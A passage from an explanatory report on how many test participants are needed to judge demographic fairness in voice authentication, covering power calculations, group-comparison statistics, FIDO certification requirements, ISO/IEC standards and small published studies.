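The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power. For FRRs of 2% and 6%, the formula gives (0.543 + 0.232)² ÷ 0.04², or about 376 attempts.

Testers must multiply 376 by the design effect, which is 3.7 if each person makes 10 attempts and the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.3. Each group then needs 376 × 3.7 ÷ 10, or about 140 people. The table compares this number with those for other aims under the same assumptions.

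| What the testers want to do | Independent attempts per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Show that FRRs of 2% and 10% differ | 138 | 52 |
| Show that an FRR of 2% is below 6% | 150 | 56 |
| Show that FRRs of 2% and 6% differ | 376 | 140 |
| Show that two FRRs of 2% are within 2 points of each other | 840 | 311 |
| Show that FRRs of 2% and 4% differ | 1,141 | 423 |
| Estimate an FRR of 2% to within 30% of its value | 1,500 | 555 |

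The last row uses the rule of 30, with 90% confidence. The other rows give the testers about an 80% chance of success if the true rates are as stated. In the second row, for instance, the group passes if it has no more than 4 errors in 150 independent attempts, and a group with a true FRR of 2% would pass 82% of the time.

A test with 60 women and 60 men could therefore show that each group's FRR is below 6%, but it would probably miss a difference between 2% and 4%. Such a test could support a claim that the system meets the limit for both sexes, but not that it works equally well for both.

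Allowing unlimited attempts per person would reduce the requirement only from 140 people per group to about 113. Recruiting more men does not make up for a shortage of women. Even if the testers knew that the men's FRR was exactly 2%, they would still need roughly 50 women to detect an FRR of 6% among them.

Researchers who study speech recognition, which turns speech into text, face the same problem. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, call it speaker paucity. They recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker first and then averaging over the group, so that talkative speakers do not dominate. The number of speakers needed in each group is then:

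*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (standard deviation between speakers)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance level and *z*₂ on the power. In their example, the groups' word error rates differ by 10 percentage points and the standard deviation between speakers is 15 points. They arrive at about 35 speakers per group, which is the number for a two-sided test, but the one-sided test they describe would need 28. Voice authentication usually needs more people because its errors are rarer and the differences of interest are smaller.

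Herron and colleagues also suggest that testers of small groups may sometimes exclude speakers with extreme results, whose difficulties may have nothing to do with their group. This would be dangerous in a test of voice authentication. In the 20-person example, it would remove the one woman with refusals and reduce the measured FRR to 0% for everyone. Whether or not she is typical of women, she is a genuine user whom the system often rejects.

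### How many groups raise the risk of false alarms

A study that compares many groups will probably find a "significant" difference even if none exists. At the 5% level, each comparison has a 5% chance of such a false alarm. With 13 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. With 40, it is 87%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 13 comparisons, the level becomes 0.38%, and the number of people needed to distinguish FRRs of 2% and 6% rises from 140 to about 250 per group. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* mentions a less strict alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Testers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a limit of 5% × its rank ÷ the number of comparisons.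 They report the difference with the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit, along with all those ranked before it.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, developed a method for the FRR that non-specialists can understand more easily. It produces a single margin of error for all groups, like the margin in an opinion poll, and allows each person to belong to several groups, such as women and people over 45. The steps are:

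1. Calculate the overall FRR and the FRR of every group.
2. Draw people at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. Keep each person's results and demographic details together.
3. Recalculate every group's FRR and record the largest change in any group.
4. Repeat many times and take a high percentile of these largest changes as the margin.

A group stands out if its FRR differs from the overall FRR by more than the margin. The margin grows with the number of groups because it comes from the largest change in any group. Schuckers and colleagues use the 97.5th percentile for a 95% interval. This is cautious, since the 95th percentile would be enough when the largest change already covers both increases and decreases.

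The team also proposes a version based on ratios. They tested both versions in simulations where each person belonged to one of 3 categories on one trait, one of 4 on another and one of 6 on a third, making 13 groups in all. The table gives their average results for an FRR of 2.5%, 10 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.2.

| People in the test | Margin (percentage points) | Group FRRs that would not stand out | Margin as a ratio |
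|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.5 | 0% to 6.0% | 558 |
| 800 | 2.3 | 0.2% to 4.8% | 4.2 |
| 1,200 | 1.8 | 0.7% to 4.3% | 2.9 |

With 400 people in the test, a group whose measured FRR was twice the overall rate would not stand out. The smallest groups had about 67 people each, far more than the four women in the example. The ratio of 558 is useless in practice and arises because a resampled group sometimes has no errors.

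In the 20-person example, the method gives a margin of about 17 percentage points at the 95th percentile. The women's FRR of 10% is 8 points above the overall 2%, which is within that margin.

Schuckers and colleagues also applied the method to a face recognition network, using police photographs of 13,160 people. The overall FRR was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 percentage points, so a group stood out if its FRR was below 2.02% or above 3.90%. Women (5.66%) and White people (5.30%) were above the upper limit. People aged 17 to 30 (3.47%) were within the limits, but they stood out when the team looked at age alone, using the ratio version and a 90% interval. Because testers could try several versions until they got the answer they prefer, Schuckers and colleagues say testers should choose one beforehand.

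The smallest and most variable group largely determines a shared margin, so adding a tiny group to a study can widen the margin enough to hide a real difference in a large group. Like other bootstraps, the method gives an estimate of zero variation for a group without errors, such as the sixteen men. It covers only the FRR, and Schuckers and colleagues note that the FAR would need a more complicated form of resampling.

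### Sex, age and accent combined

Differences between groups may appear only when testers combine traits such as sex and age. A system might work well on average for women and for older people, but badly for older women. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch speech recognition in which the gap between the sexes was smallest among children and the gap between age groups was largest among women. Comparing all men with all women would have missed both patterns.

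Combining traits also helps avoid false explanations. In one speech dataset that Herron and colleagues discuss, men had twice the word error rate of women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American. The difference between the sexes may therefore partly reflect accent or dialect.

However, each additional trait divides the participants into smaller groups. Two sexes, four age bands and five accents make 40 combinations. A test with 140 people in each combination would need 5,600 people. The 20-person example would average half a person per combination.

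Those 5,600 people are enough only if each group has an equal quota. Recruiting groups in proportion to their share of customers would take far more people. Suppose that half of a bank's customers are women, a fifth are over 60, and 5% have a particular accent, and that these traits are unrelated. One customer in 200 would then be a woman over 60 with that accent, so finding 140 such women would require recruiting about 28,000 people.

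Much larger studies in other fields have the same difficulty. *KAISEN* (2026) examined fairness in models that predict patients' medical risks. It estimates that detecting a gap of 0.05 in its fairness measure with 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, although its simulations gave 73% power at that size and 88% at 12,000. None of its 78 groups had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The paper therefore recommends reporting, for each comparison, the smallest gap that the data could have detected. Reporting this for voice tests would also help readers see how little "no difference found" may mean.

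When a combination has too few people, testers can merge it with similar ones. Herron and colleagues suggest, for example, treating middle-aged speakers as one group, because voices change little during those years. They also accept an "other" category for rare groups, though they acknowledge that it hides differences within it. A merged result applies only to the merged group, so an average over Indian, Polish and Thai speakers is weak evidence about any one of the three accents.

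Another option is a mixed-effects regression, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* also describes. This statistical model estimates the separate effects of sex, age and accent from all participants at once, and allows for differences between individuals. It needs fewer people than 40 separate comparisons if testers assume that each trait has the same effect regardless of the others. But the model then can't detect a problem that affects only older women. Testers can add terms for combinations of traits, but then they again need enough people in each combination.

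If a group is too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking at other evidence, such as how the system makes its decisions and what features it uses. For voice authentication, testers could check whether the training data included speakers with the group's accent. They may find a reason to expect a problem this way, but they cannot calculate the group's error rate from such evidence.

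### Small groups in published studies

Published research on bias in speaker verification also often uses too few speakers. VoxCeleb1's original test list contains 37,720 comparisons from only 40 people. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding consider this sample too small for a defensible evaluation, and the list's error curve is visibly irregular. The percentages they report imply that 25 of the 40 speakers are American, 5 are British and 3 are Irish, while the remaining 7 come from six other nationalities.

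Qu and colleagues' work shows how unstable results on this list can be. They compared Fair-Gate, their method for reducing the gap between the sexes, with three other models. They measured fairness with the adapted Gini index, on which a score of 0 means that men and women have equal error rates.

| Model | 40-speaker list | Extended list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
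| Network trained to ignore sex | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| VoxDisentangler | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Fair-Gate | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Fair-Gate has the worst score of the four on the 40-speaker list and the best on the two larger ones. A researcher with only the small list would have concluded that the method made the system less fair. Qu and colleagues point out that estimates from the smallest list are more sensitive to the choice of comparisons and the exact threshold. This could plausibly explain the reversal, but they give no confidence intervals for readers to check. The two larger lists agree, but they draw on almost the same speakers.

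The larger lists do not solve the problem for small groups, because the hard list includes any combination of sex and nationality with at least five speakers. The table shows some of the false acceptance rates from Toussaint Hutiri and Ding's audit, which describes them as ratios to the overall rate. They seem to be ratios to the rate for American men, since American men score exactly 1 and most other groups score higher.

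| Group | Speakers | Possible pairs | Relative FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican men | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Irish women | 5 | 10 | 0.9 |
| German women | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Italian women | 5 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Indian women | 11 | 55 | 13.0 |
| British women | 88 | 3,828 | 7.9 |
| American women | 368 | 67,528 | 2.1 |
| American men | 431 | 92,665 | 1.0 |

The four groups of five speakers range from no false acceptances to ten times the reference rate. One or two pairs of similar voices could account for the whole difference. The zero for Mexican men does not prove that the system is secure for them, since ten pairs without a false acceptance leave an upper bound of 26% even if all ten are independent. The figure for Indian women is alarming and should be checked in a larger test, but it comes from only 11 voices.

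The same caution applies to the later analysis by Hutiri and colleagues, in which German women had 3.8 times the equal error rate (EER) of Australian women. The hard list has 5 German and 12 Australian women, and the analysis gives no intervals. German men had the lowest detection cost of any group in the analysis, but that result appears to come from four men at most. The hard list contains no German men, which means that VoxCeleb1 has fewer than five.

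Toussaint Hutiri and Ding acknowledge that some of their groups are too small, but say the differences they found persist in large groups. The detection costs partly support this. In each of the five nationalities with the most speakers (American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian), women had a higher cost than men. The British result, with 88 women and 127 men, is much harder to dismiss as chance than any result from five people. The pattern reverses for the Irish and Norwegians, who have between 5 and 13 speakers of each sex. Irish women also did better than the overall average, although according to the audit's text, American women were the only female group to do so.

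A very large number of trials can make it easy to miss that a test included too few people. Kamel and colleagues report 12 million trial evaluations in their benchmark, but they explain that this is the total number of scoring operations across models and conditions, not the number of independent pairs of speakers.

*VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people and models perceive the identity of a voice, is an example of honest reporting on small groups. It measures how well each model's similarity scores correlate with listeners' judgments in five groups defined by social background and pronunciation. The correlation differed by 0.11 to 0.17 between the best and worst groups, and ten of the eleven models did worst on the same group. The researchers publish these differences but do not test them for significance, because each group has only 20 speakers.

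## What certification schemes and standards require

A developer who wants independent backing for an accuracy claim can pay a laboratory to test the product under a certification scheme. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords, runs one scheme that accepts voice products. Its requirements set a minimum number of participants and quotas for sex and age, and include the calculations behind these numbers. The current version, 4.1, is from January 2025, and the Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists it as active.

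### How a product earns a FIDO certificate

An accredited laboratory tests the complete product, from the microphone to the final decision, in a scenario evaluation. The vendor chooses the threshold, which must stay the same for both error rates. Each participant enrols and then makes 10 genuine login attempts, and each attempt may allow several tries. The laboratory later measures the false acceptance rate (FAR) by fully cross-comparing the stored recordings.

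The FIDO Alliance offers four levels of certificate:

| Requirement | BioLevels 1 and 2 | BioLevels 1+ and 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of participants | 25 | 245 |
| FAR limit in the laboratory | 1% | 0.01% |
| FRR limit in the laboratory | 7% | 5% |
| Vendor's own evidence for a FAR of 0.01% and an FRR of 5% | Required | Optional |

Levels 1 and 2 differ only in how well the product must resist fakes such as replayed recordings. One passage of the requirements assigns the FAR limits differently, setting 1% for levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for levels 2 and 2+. This is probably a mistake, because by the scheme's own arithmetic 25 people cannot support a rate of 0.01%. A Level 2 certificate for a fingerprint product also used the 1% limit, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*.

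To pass, a product needs an upper confidence bound below each limit. The scheme uses a one-sided bound at 80% confidence, which is more lenient than the 95% bounds in the earlier calculations. If the bound is accurate, a product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of passing, compared with 5% under a 95% bound. The Alliance justifies this by arguing that results vary from test to test, so vendors who don't want to fail will build products much better than the limit. That may well be true of most vendors, but a pass doesn't show that a particular product is much better than the limit.

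### Who takes part

The participants must resemble the target market in age and sex, within fixed quotas:

- Men and women must each make up 40% to 60% of the group.
- The age bands 18 to 30, 31 to 50, and 51 and over must each make up 25% to 40%.
- Three bands of skin tone must also each make up 25% to 40%.

Under the age and sex quotas in an international standard for access control, a test of 25 people needs at least 10 women and at least 7 people over 50. There is no quota for accent or language, although accent can change a voice system's errors considerably. Skin tone has no direct effect on a voice.

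Several other rules make the test easier than everyday use. Participants must already be familiar with the product and may practise before each stage. All the recordings may come from one visit, which the FIDO Alliance justifies by saying that the test focuses on false acceptances. A single-visit test doesn't measure how ageing references affect the FRR. The laboratory must vary the conditions between attempts, and the requirements include suggestions for faces, fingerprints and irises, but not for voices. If someone cannot enrol after three attempts, the laboratory recruits an extra person. It reports the failure-to-enrol rate separately.

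### From 245 people to one in 10,000

If a test finds no false acceptances, the laboratory applies the rule of 3. At 80% confidence the 3 becomes 1.61. The calculation for the FAR counts pairs of people:

245 × 244 ÷ 2 = 29,890 pairs

1.61 ÷ 29,890 ≈ 0.0054%

This is well below the limit of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The FIDO Alliance notes that 180 people would be enough at 80% confidence. It asks for 245 because they form 29,890 pairs, and the ordinary rule of 3, at 95% confidence, then gives 3 ÷ 29,890, which rounds to 0.0100%. In the smaller test, 25 people form 300 pairs, so the bound at 80% confidence is 1.61 ÷ 300, or about 0.54%, which is below the 1% limit.

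The calculation for the FRR counts people:

1.61 ÷ 25 ≈ 6.4%

The 6.4% bound is just below the 7% limit. At 95% confidence the bound would be 12%, and a test with no errors would need about 43 people to meet the limit. The calculation counts each participant's 10 attempts as one, which is the most cautious assumption about how similar one person's attempts are. The 6.4% figure is therefore weak because of its low confidence level, not because of how it counts attempts.

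The FAR calculation instead assumes that all pairs are independent, although each of the 245 people belongs to 244 of them. The table compares this with the most cautious count, which uses only pairs that have nobody in common.

| People | 80% bound if every pair counts | 80% bound if only pairs sharing no person count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.54% (300 pairs) | 13% (12 pairs) |
| 245 | 0.0054% (29,890 pairs) | 1.3% (122 pairs) |

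Fogliato and colleagues' formula for the effective number of pairs shows how strongly pairs can be correlated before the claims fail. The 25-person bound stays below 1% as long as the correlation between two pairs that share a person is less than about 0.019. The 245-person bound stays below 0.01% only if that correlation is less than about 0.0018. At a correlation of 0.01, the 29,890 pairs would be equivalent to about 5,100 independent pairs, and the bound would be roughly 1 in 3,200. The correlation may be that small when false acceptances are so rare, but a test with no false acceptances cannot confirm it.

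The laboratory also counts comparisons between men and women, which NIST leaves out of its evaluations. In a balanced group of 245, about half the pairs are mixed. If the test produces no false accepts, the 14,884 same-sex pairs give an 80% upper bound of 0.0108%, slightly over the 0.01% limit, even if they are all independent. A group with the minimum of 98 women has 4,753 female pairs, which give a bound of 0.034%. A system can therefore be certified at 1 in 10,000 without evidence that its false accept rate between women is that low.

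A voice test at the higher levels needs 245 different people, since each person has only one voice. Fingerprint testers may count up to four fingers of one person as separate participants if at least 123 people take part.

### When the test finds errors

If any errors occur, the laboratory calculates the bound by bootstrapping. For the FAR, the FIDO Alliance prescribes these steps for a test with *n* people:

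1. Draw *n* people at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each person drawn, draw *n* − 1 references belonging to other people, again allowing repeats.
3. For each person drawn, draw from that person's recorded attempts in the same way.
4. Calculate the FAR of the resulting data set.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the value that 80% of the results fall below.

The procedure for the FRR is the same without the references.

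The Alliance simulated a test with 245 people and 298,900 impostor trials to show how many errors a product is allowed. The 80% bound reached 1 in 10,000 at 23 false acceptances, a measured rate of about 1 in 13,000. A 95% bound would have allowed only 17, or about 1 in 18,000. The simulation spread the errors randomly over all the trials, but in a real test a few pairs of similar voices may cause most of them. The number of errors would then vary more from one resampled data set to the next, so fewer would normally be allowed.

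The FAR procedure closely resembles the two-level bootstrap that gave overly narrow intervals in Fogliato and colleagues' simulations, and it could plausibly have the same fault. Suppose one participant is a "lamb", whose reference many other voices match. In a new test, that person would be either present or absent for everybody. The bootstrap instead selects references separately for each person drawn, so the lamb appears more often for some people and less often for others, and the effect averages out. The resampled FARs then vary less than the results of real tests with new people would. The simulations used 50 people and two-sided 95% intervals, though, so they do not show how far off the 80% bound would be with 245 people.

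The FRR bound should be more reliable at limits of 5% and 7%, because the two-level bootstrap failed for the FRR only when errors were very rare.

For the 20-person example, the bootstrap gives an 80% bound on the FRR of about 3.5%, half the 7% limit, even though the system refused one woman four times in ten attempts. With no false acceptances, the bound on the FAR is 1.61 ÷ 190, or 0.85%, which is also within its limit. The study's error rates would therefore qualify for the lower levels, but the study would fail because it has too few people, too few women and nobody over 50.

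### The vendor's own data

The 25-person levels test for a FAR of 1 in 100. To be certified, the vendor must also attest to a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better, at an FRR of no more than 5%, based on its own test of at least 245 people using the same procedures. Vendors can attest to lower rates with larger groups, up to 775 people for 1 in 100,000.

The laboratory reviews the vendor's report and compares the claim with its own results. The average false acceptance rate (FAR) from the laboratory's bootstrap must be no higher than the vendor's figure. A test with 25 people and 10 attempts each has 6,000 impostor trials, so even one false acceptance gives a FAR of 1 in 6,000, which exceeds a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000.

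How well this check works depends on how strongly the results within each pair are correlated. A product with a true FAR of 0.1%, ten times the claimed rate, would have only a 0.2% chance of producing no false acceptances if all 6,000 trials were independent. If the 20 trials within each pair always gave the same result and the 300 pairs were independent, the chance would be 74%. The check can detect a claim that is far off, but it cannot replace an independent test of the 1 in 10,000 figure.

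A buyer may still see only the vendor's own figures. The FIDO Alliance runs a metadata service that tells banks and other organisations about certified products. The service's biometric entries include the certification level and the self-attested FAR and FRR, according to the Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements*. The laboratory sends its full report to the vendor and the Alliance, and only the vendor may share it further. A bank that wants the measured rates and the make-up of the test group must therefore ask the vendor.

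### The optional check on groups

A vendor can also ask for a check on differences between groups, but only at the levels with at least 245 participants. Participants report their own age, gender and skin tone. The FRR must be below 6% in each of three age bands, two genders and three skin tone bands, at the same threshold as in the main test. People who describe their gender as "other" count in the overall results but not in this check, because there are too few of them.

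The vendor, the laboratory and the FIDO Alliance's biometric secretariat can agree to examine other traits, and the Alliance gives spoken language as an example for voice products. Without such an agreement, a voice product can pass the check even if nobody has looked at how it handles different accents or languages.

The Alliance says it chose a fixed limit instead of comparing groups with one another because each group may have little more than 50 people. It simulated tests with various group sizes and degrees of correlation between attempts, then set the limit at 6% to keep the risk of wrongly singling out a group below 5%. It cites work by Michael Schuckers, whose shared margin of error for group comparisons addresses the same risk.

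Controlling false alarms in this way protects vendors more than users. The limit appears to apply to the measured rate. If so, a group of 62 people with a true FRR of 8% would pass about one time in six, assuming 10 attempts each and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts. A product could also wrongly reject men 1% of the time and women 5.5% of the time and still pass, because both rates are below the limit. The check covers each trait separately, so it could also miss a problem that affects only older women.

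There is no limit on the false acceptance rate for any group. This is a serious gap for voice products. Estevez and Ferrer found the largest accent differences in false acceptances, and checking the false rejection rate against a limit cannot reveal those differences.

### What the ISO/IEC standards ask of testers

The FIDO scheme takes much of its method from ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general international standard for testing biometric accuracy. According to ISO (2021), the standard sets requirements for test protocols to reduce bias, obtain the best estimate of real-world performance for the effort spent, and clarify the limits of the results. It covers how testers select participants, decide the size of a test, estimate uncertainty and report results across different factors. It does not cover deliberate attacks. The annex on test size and random uncertainty is informative, so it offers guidance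 rather than requirements.

The FIDO requirements repeat several of the standard's rules, some of which would change how a small study handles its data. The sampling plan must prevent a few unusually frequent users from dominating the results. Testers may exclude data only for reasons set in advance and unrelated to the scores. For instance, they could not drop the woman with four refusals in the 20-person example because her results looked unusual. If they suspect someone misused the system, they need outside confirmation before deleting any data.

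The standard's reporting list is also useful to a reader who wants to judge an accuracy claim. Following it, the FIDO Alliance requires a laboratory to report:

- the number of participants, visits and attempts per visit
- participants' ages, genders and other demographic details
- how the testers recruited them, whom they excluded, and how closely the group matched the target population
- how familiar the participants were with the system
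- the time between enrolment and later attempts
- the thresholds, and the FAR and FRR at each one
- failures to enrol and failures to capture a usable recording
- the estimated uncertainty and the method behind it
- any departures from the standard, with reasons

The headline claim of the 20-person study includes almost none of these items. A study that reported all of them could still be too small, but readers could see that.

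According to ISO (2024), ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets requirements for measuring and reporting differences between demographic groups, including differences in failures to enrol, error rates and processing time. Testers must state the statistical uncertainty. They also need to know the demographic make-up of the population of interest, which a vendor selling to many different customers may not know. The standard explicitly covers sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It gives no guidance on finding the cause of a difference.

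The ISO standard includes both differences and ratios for comparing two groups. For three or more, it lists the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the largest error rate to the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* groups' rates. The geometric mean is zero whenever one group has no errors, so the second measure will often be unusable in small tests. Testers may also compare each group with a fixed benchmark, the option the FIDO Alliance adopted. Separate clauses cover sampling the target population and the necessary sample size, and an annex gives a worked example of estimating that size.

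ISO has marked 19795-1 for revision, and the project to revise 19795-10 began in January 2025, three months after that standard was published, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*. A report that claims to follow either standard should therefore name the edition.

A related technical report, ISO/IEC TR 22116, reviews evidence on demographic differences. It has chapters on faces, fingerprints and irises but none on voices, because it considers only technologies with quantitative information on the subject (ISO, 2021). Such information did exist for voice, for example in the 2013 Idiap evaluation. The report's questions about study design also apply to voice. Before starting, researchers should decide whether they are looking for differences in false rejections or false acceptances, and whether in scores or final decisions. They should decide whether to use self-reported categories or measurable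 traits, which for voice might mean gender or pitch. They should also look for other factors that could explain a difference, such as background noise if the men all called from quiet offices and the women from busy streets.

### Which rules are binding

ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or certification scheme requires them. FIDO certification is also voluntary, and it does not always require a biometric test. The FIDO Alliance certifies complete authenticators, the devices or software that log a user in, on a scale of levels separate from its biometric certification. A certified biometric component is optional at levels 1 and 2 but mandatory from level 3 upwards for authenticators that use biometrics. A voice login product could therefore hold a FIDO certificate at level 1 or 2 without an accredited laboratory having measured its FAR or FRR.

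The scheme also fits some uses of voice better than others. In a FIDO authenticator, the voice recording and the stored reference must stay on the user's device, whereas a bank's telephone helpline normally keeps them on a central server. Laboratories can evaluate products that send data to a remote service, but the Alliance's separate programme for remote identity checks covers only faces.

NIST wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* for US federal agencies, and other organisations can choose to follow them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, certifies identity services against the guidelines. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, Kantara's criteria for the latest revision cover the detection of injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a fake recording directly into the software. Detecting these attacks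 would not show that a voice system works equally well for women and men.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. But its list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so one-to-one voice login normally falls outside the Act's data rules. A product that also searches callers' voices for known fraudsters may lose that exemption because it has another purpose. Data protection law applies to voice login either way.

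### What certified voice products have shown

Several voice products have certificates or test letters, but "certified" and "ISO" can refer to quite different tests. Sensory's TrulySecure, which combines face and voice recognition, became "FIDO UAF certified" in 2015, according to Biometric Update's *TrulySecure biometric authentication solution now FIDO UAF certified*. The certificate showed that the product followed UAF, a protocol for communication between a device and an online service. The FIDO Alliance did not publish version 1.0 of its biometric accuracy requirements until 2019.

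Other letters concern tests with fake voices. In September 2025 the laboratory iBeta (2025) confirmed that it had tested Youverse's voice product on two phones under ISO/IEC 30107-3. That standard covers presentation attack detection, which means recognising fakes such as replayed recordings. It is not a test of the FAR or the FRR. A buyer who sees "ISO-compliant" on a voice product should check whether the standard is 30107 or 19795.

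A South Korean certificate is closer to what a bank might want. According to Biometric Update's *Phonexia voice biometrics certified for financial services by South Korean institute*, the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute certified Phonexia's voice biometrics for financial services in a process that can take up to a year. Phonexia advertises over 96% accuracy from three seconds of speech, but buyers cannot compare that single percentage with FIDO's separate limits for false acceptance and false rejection rates.

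The first products certified under FIDO's biometric programme were the fingerprint readers in Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones. Biometric Update's *FIDO Biometric Component Certification* lists no certified voice product, but it is a news index, not a complete register. For Elan's certified fingerprint product, Biometric Update reported a FAR of 0% against a limit of 1%, and an FRR of 3.6% against a limit of 7%. If a voice product achieved the same FAR with the minimum of 25 people, the scheme's own arithmetic would support a claim that the true rate is no higher than 0.54%, or about 1 in 190.

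## How to check an accuracy claim from a small study

Certification laboratories seldom test research prototypes, so readers usually have to judge an accuracy claim from the paper itself. The nine steps below require only the paper and a calculator.

Most of the examples come from four published tests, which report enough detail to check but are not a survey of the field. All four teams added a second signal to speech. Three built a prototype to record it, while VoiceGesture ran on ordinary phones.

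- Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Voice*, fixed motion sensors to the straps of a helmet to record how a speaker's jaw and cheeks move.
- Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AuthGlass*, built glasses with 16 microphones, two of which pick up vibrations through the nose.
- Zhang and Yang (2021), in *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices*, tested VoiceGesture. A phone emits a very high tone, and the echo from the moving lips, tongue and jaw helps to show that a live person is speaking.
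- Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, tested VAuth, which compares the microphone's recording with vibrations from a sensor on the user's body.

| Study | People | Ages | Accents | Trials | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineza and colleagues | 43 (31 men, 12 women) | 18–44 | About half native English speakers | Two sessions per activity, cut into 2.5-second pieces | Median EER of 1% or lower |
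| Xu and colleagues | 42 (28 men, 14 women) | 18–42 | 37 Chinese, 2 South Asian, 2 Arabic, 1 American | 3,780 genuine recordings | 97% authentication accuracy |
| Zhang and Yang | 21 (11 men, 10 women) | 21–35 | Native and non-native, numbers not given | 2,100 genuine, 1,000 replayed, 600 mimicked | Over 99% accuracy, EER around 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 18 (sexes not given) | Not given | Not given | 30 commands in each of six situations | Almost perfect matching regardless of accent or language |

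### Step 1: restate the claim

The reader first needs to know which errors the headline accuracy figure includes and what threshold was used. A paper fails this check if it reports a single percentage that could mean several things.

*Two-step Authentication* (2026), which combines voice and face recognition, reports 98.9% accuracy for its voice model. It also reports a precision of 88.65%, the share of acceptances that were genuine, and a recall of 86.48%, normally the share of genuine trials accepted. That recall implies a false rejection rate (FRR) of about 13.5%.

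If the three figures come from one test at one threshold, you can also calculate the FAR from them. Out of every 100 genuine trials, the system accepts 86.5 and refuses 13.5. For the precision to be 88.65%, it must also accept about 11.1 impostors. These 24.6 errors are 1.1% of all trials, so there must be about 2,240 trials in total, including 2,140 impostor trials. The FAR is then 11.1 ÷ 2,140, or about 0.5%. The system is 98.9% accurate, yet it refuses more than one genuine attempt in eight. A system that refused everybody would be 95.5% accurate on the same trials.

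The 97% in *AuthGlass* also needs restating, because it measures identification among about six people, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. Xu and colleagues divided their 42 participants into seven sets, presumably of six people each. They trained the system on six sets and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until every set had served as the test. For each test recording, the system had to identify the speaker from among the people in that set. The result gives neither a FAR nor an FRR, because the system never had to reject a stranger.

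### Step 2: identify the target population

The next step is to compare the intended users described in the introduction with the people who were tested. It is a warning sign if the two groups do not resemble each other.

Ineza and colleagues propose their device for soldiers, air traffic controllers, bankers and emergency staff, but their participants were students from the authors' own university department. *AuthGlass* describes glasses for driving, cooking and factory work, but the team recorded 41 students and one member of staff, seated in a quiet conference room. Any claim about soldiers or factory workers therefore assumes that they would get similar results, although neither mismatch proves that the system would fail in its intended use.

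If a paper names no target population, its results apply only to people like the participants.

### Step 3: count people, not recordings

A paper fails this check when it emphasizes thousands of recordings and mentions the number of speakers only in passing. *A Lightweight Dual-Factor Acoustic Authentication System via Cascaded GMM-DTW Architecture* (2026) uses a public dataset of six people saying the digits 0 to 9. Its 150 genuine trials come from three of them, and its 500 impostor recordings come from the other three. The system also had 450 training recordings of each enrolled person, far more than a bank could ask of a customer.

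Readers should repeat the count for every result, because the number of people often shrinks within a paper. Ineza and colleagues report 43 participants, but only 32 took part in the seated test and 11 in each of the two walking tests. They still give 43 in the captions for the seated results, although the percentages fit only 32. For example, 71.9% is 23 people out of 32.

They also tried to fool the system with motion reconstructed from video. None of the hundreds of attempts succeeded, but they targeted only five users. With so few users, the 95% upper bound on the share who would be vulnerable to such an attack is 45%.

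The 600 mimicry attempts against VoiceGesture came from four imitators. Zhang and Yang report accuracy above 98% up to a metre from a smart speaker, but that result comes from one participant.

### Step 4: tabulate sex, age and accent

The reader should make a small table of participants by sex, age and accent, and check that the counts for each trait add up to the total number of participants. The most obvious problem is a trait that the paper doesn't report. For example, the VAuth paper's section on its user study doesn't give the sex or age of its 18 users, so a reader can't tell from it whether any were women.

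Subgroup counts can also disagree with the stated total. Ineza and colleagues list 9 women who are native speakers and 4 who are not, which makes 13, but give the total as 12. The slip is minor, but in a group this small, one person is 8% of the women. The table also shows that any result for women who are not native speakers would come from four people.

A study can't support an accuracy claim for demographic groups it didn't test. VoiceGesture's test had almost equal numbers of men and women but included nobody over 35. Zhang and Yang acknowledge that their participants were young and educated, and they call for a more diverse test.

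*AuthGlass* reports its participants' demographics well. Its appendix gives totals for sex and accent, the spread of ages, and the participants' fields of study. Of the 42 participants, 37 share a Chinese accent. The results are therefore more relevant to Chinese speakers of English, whose most likely impostors may have the same accent, and nearly uninformative about anyone else.

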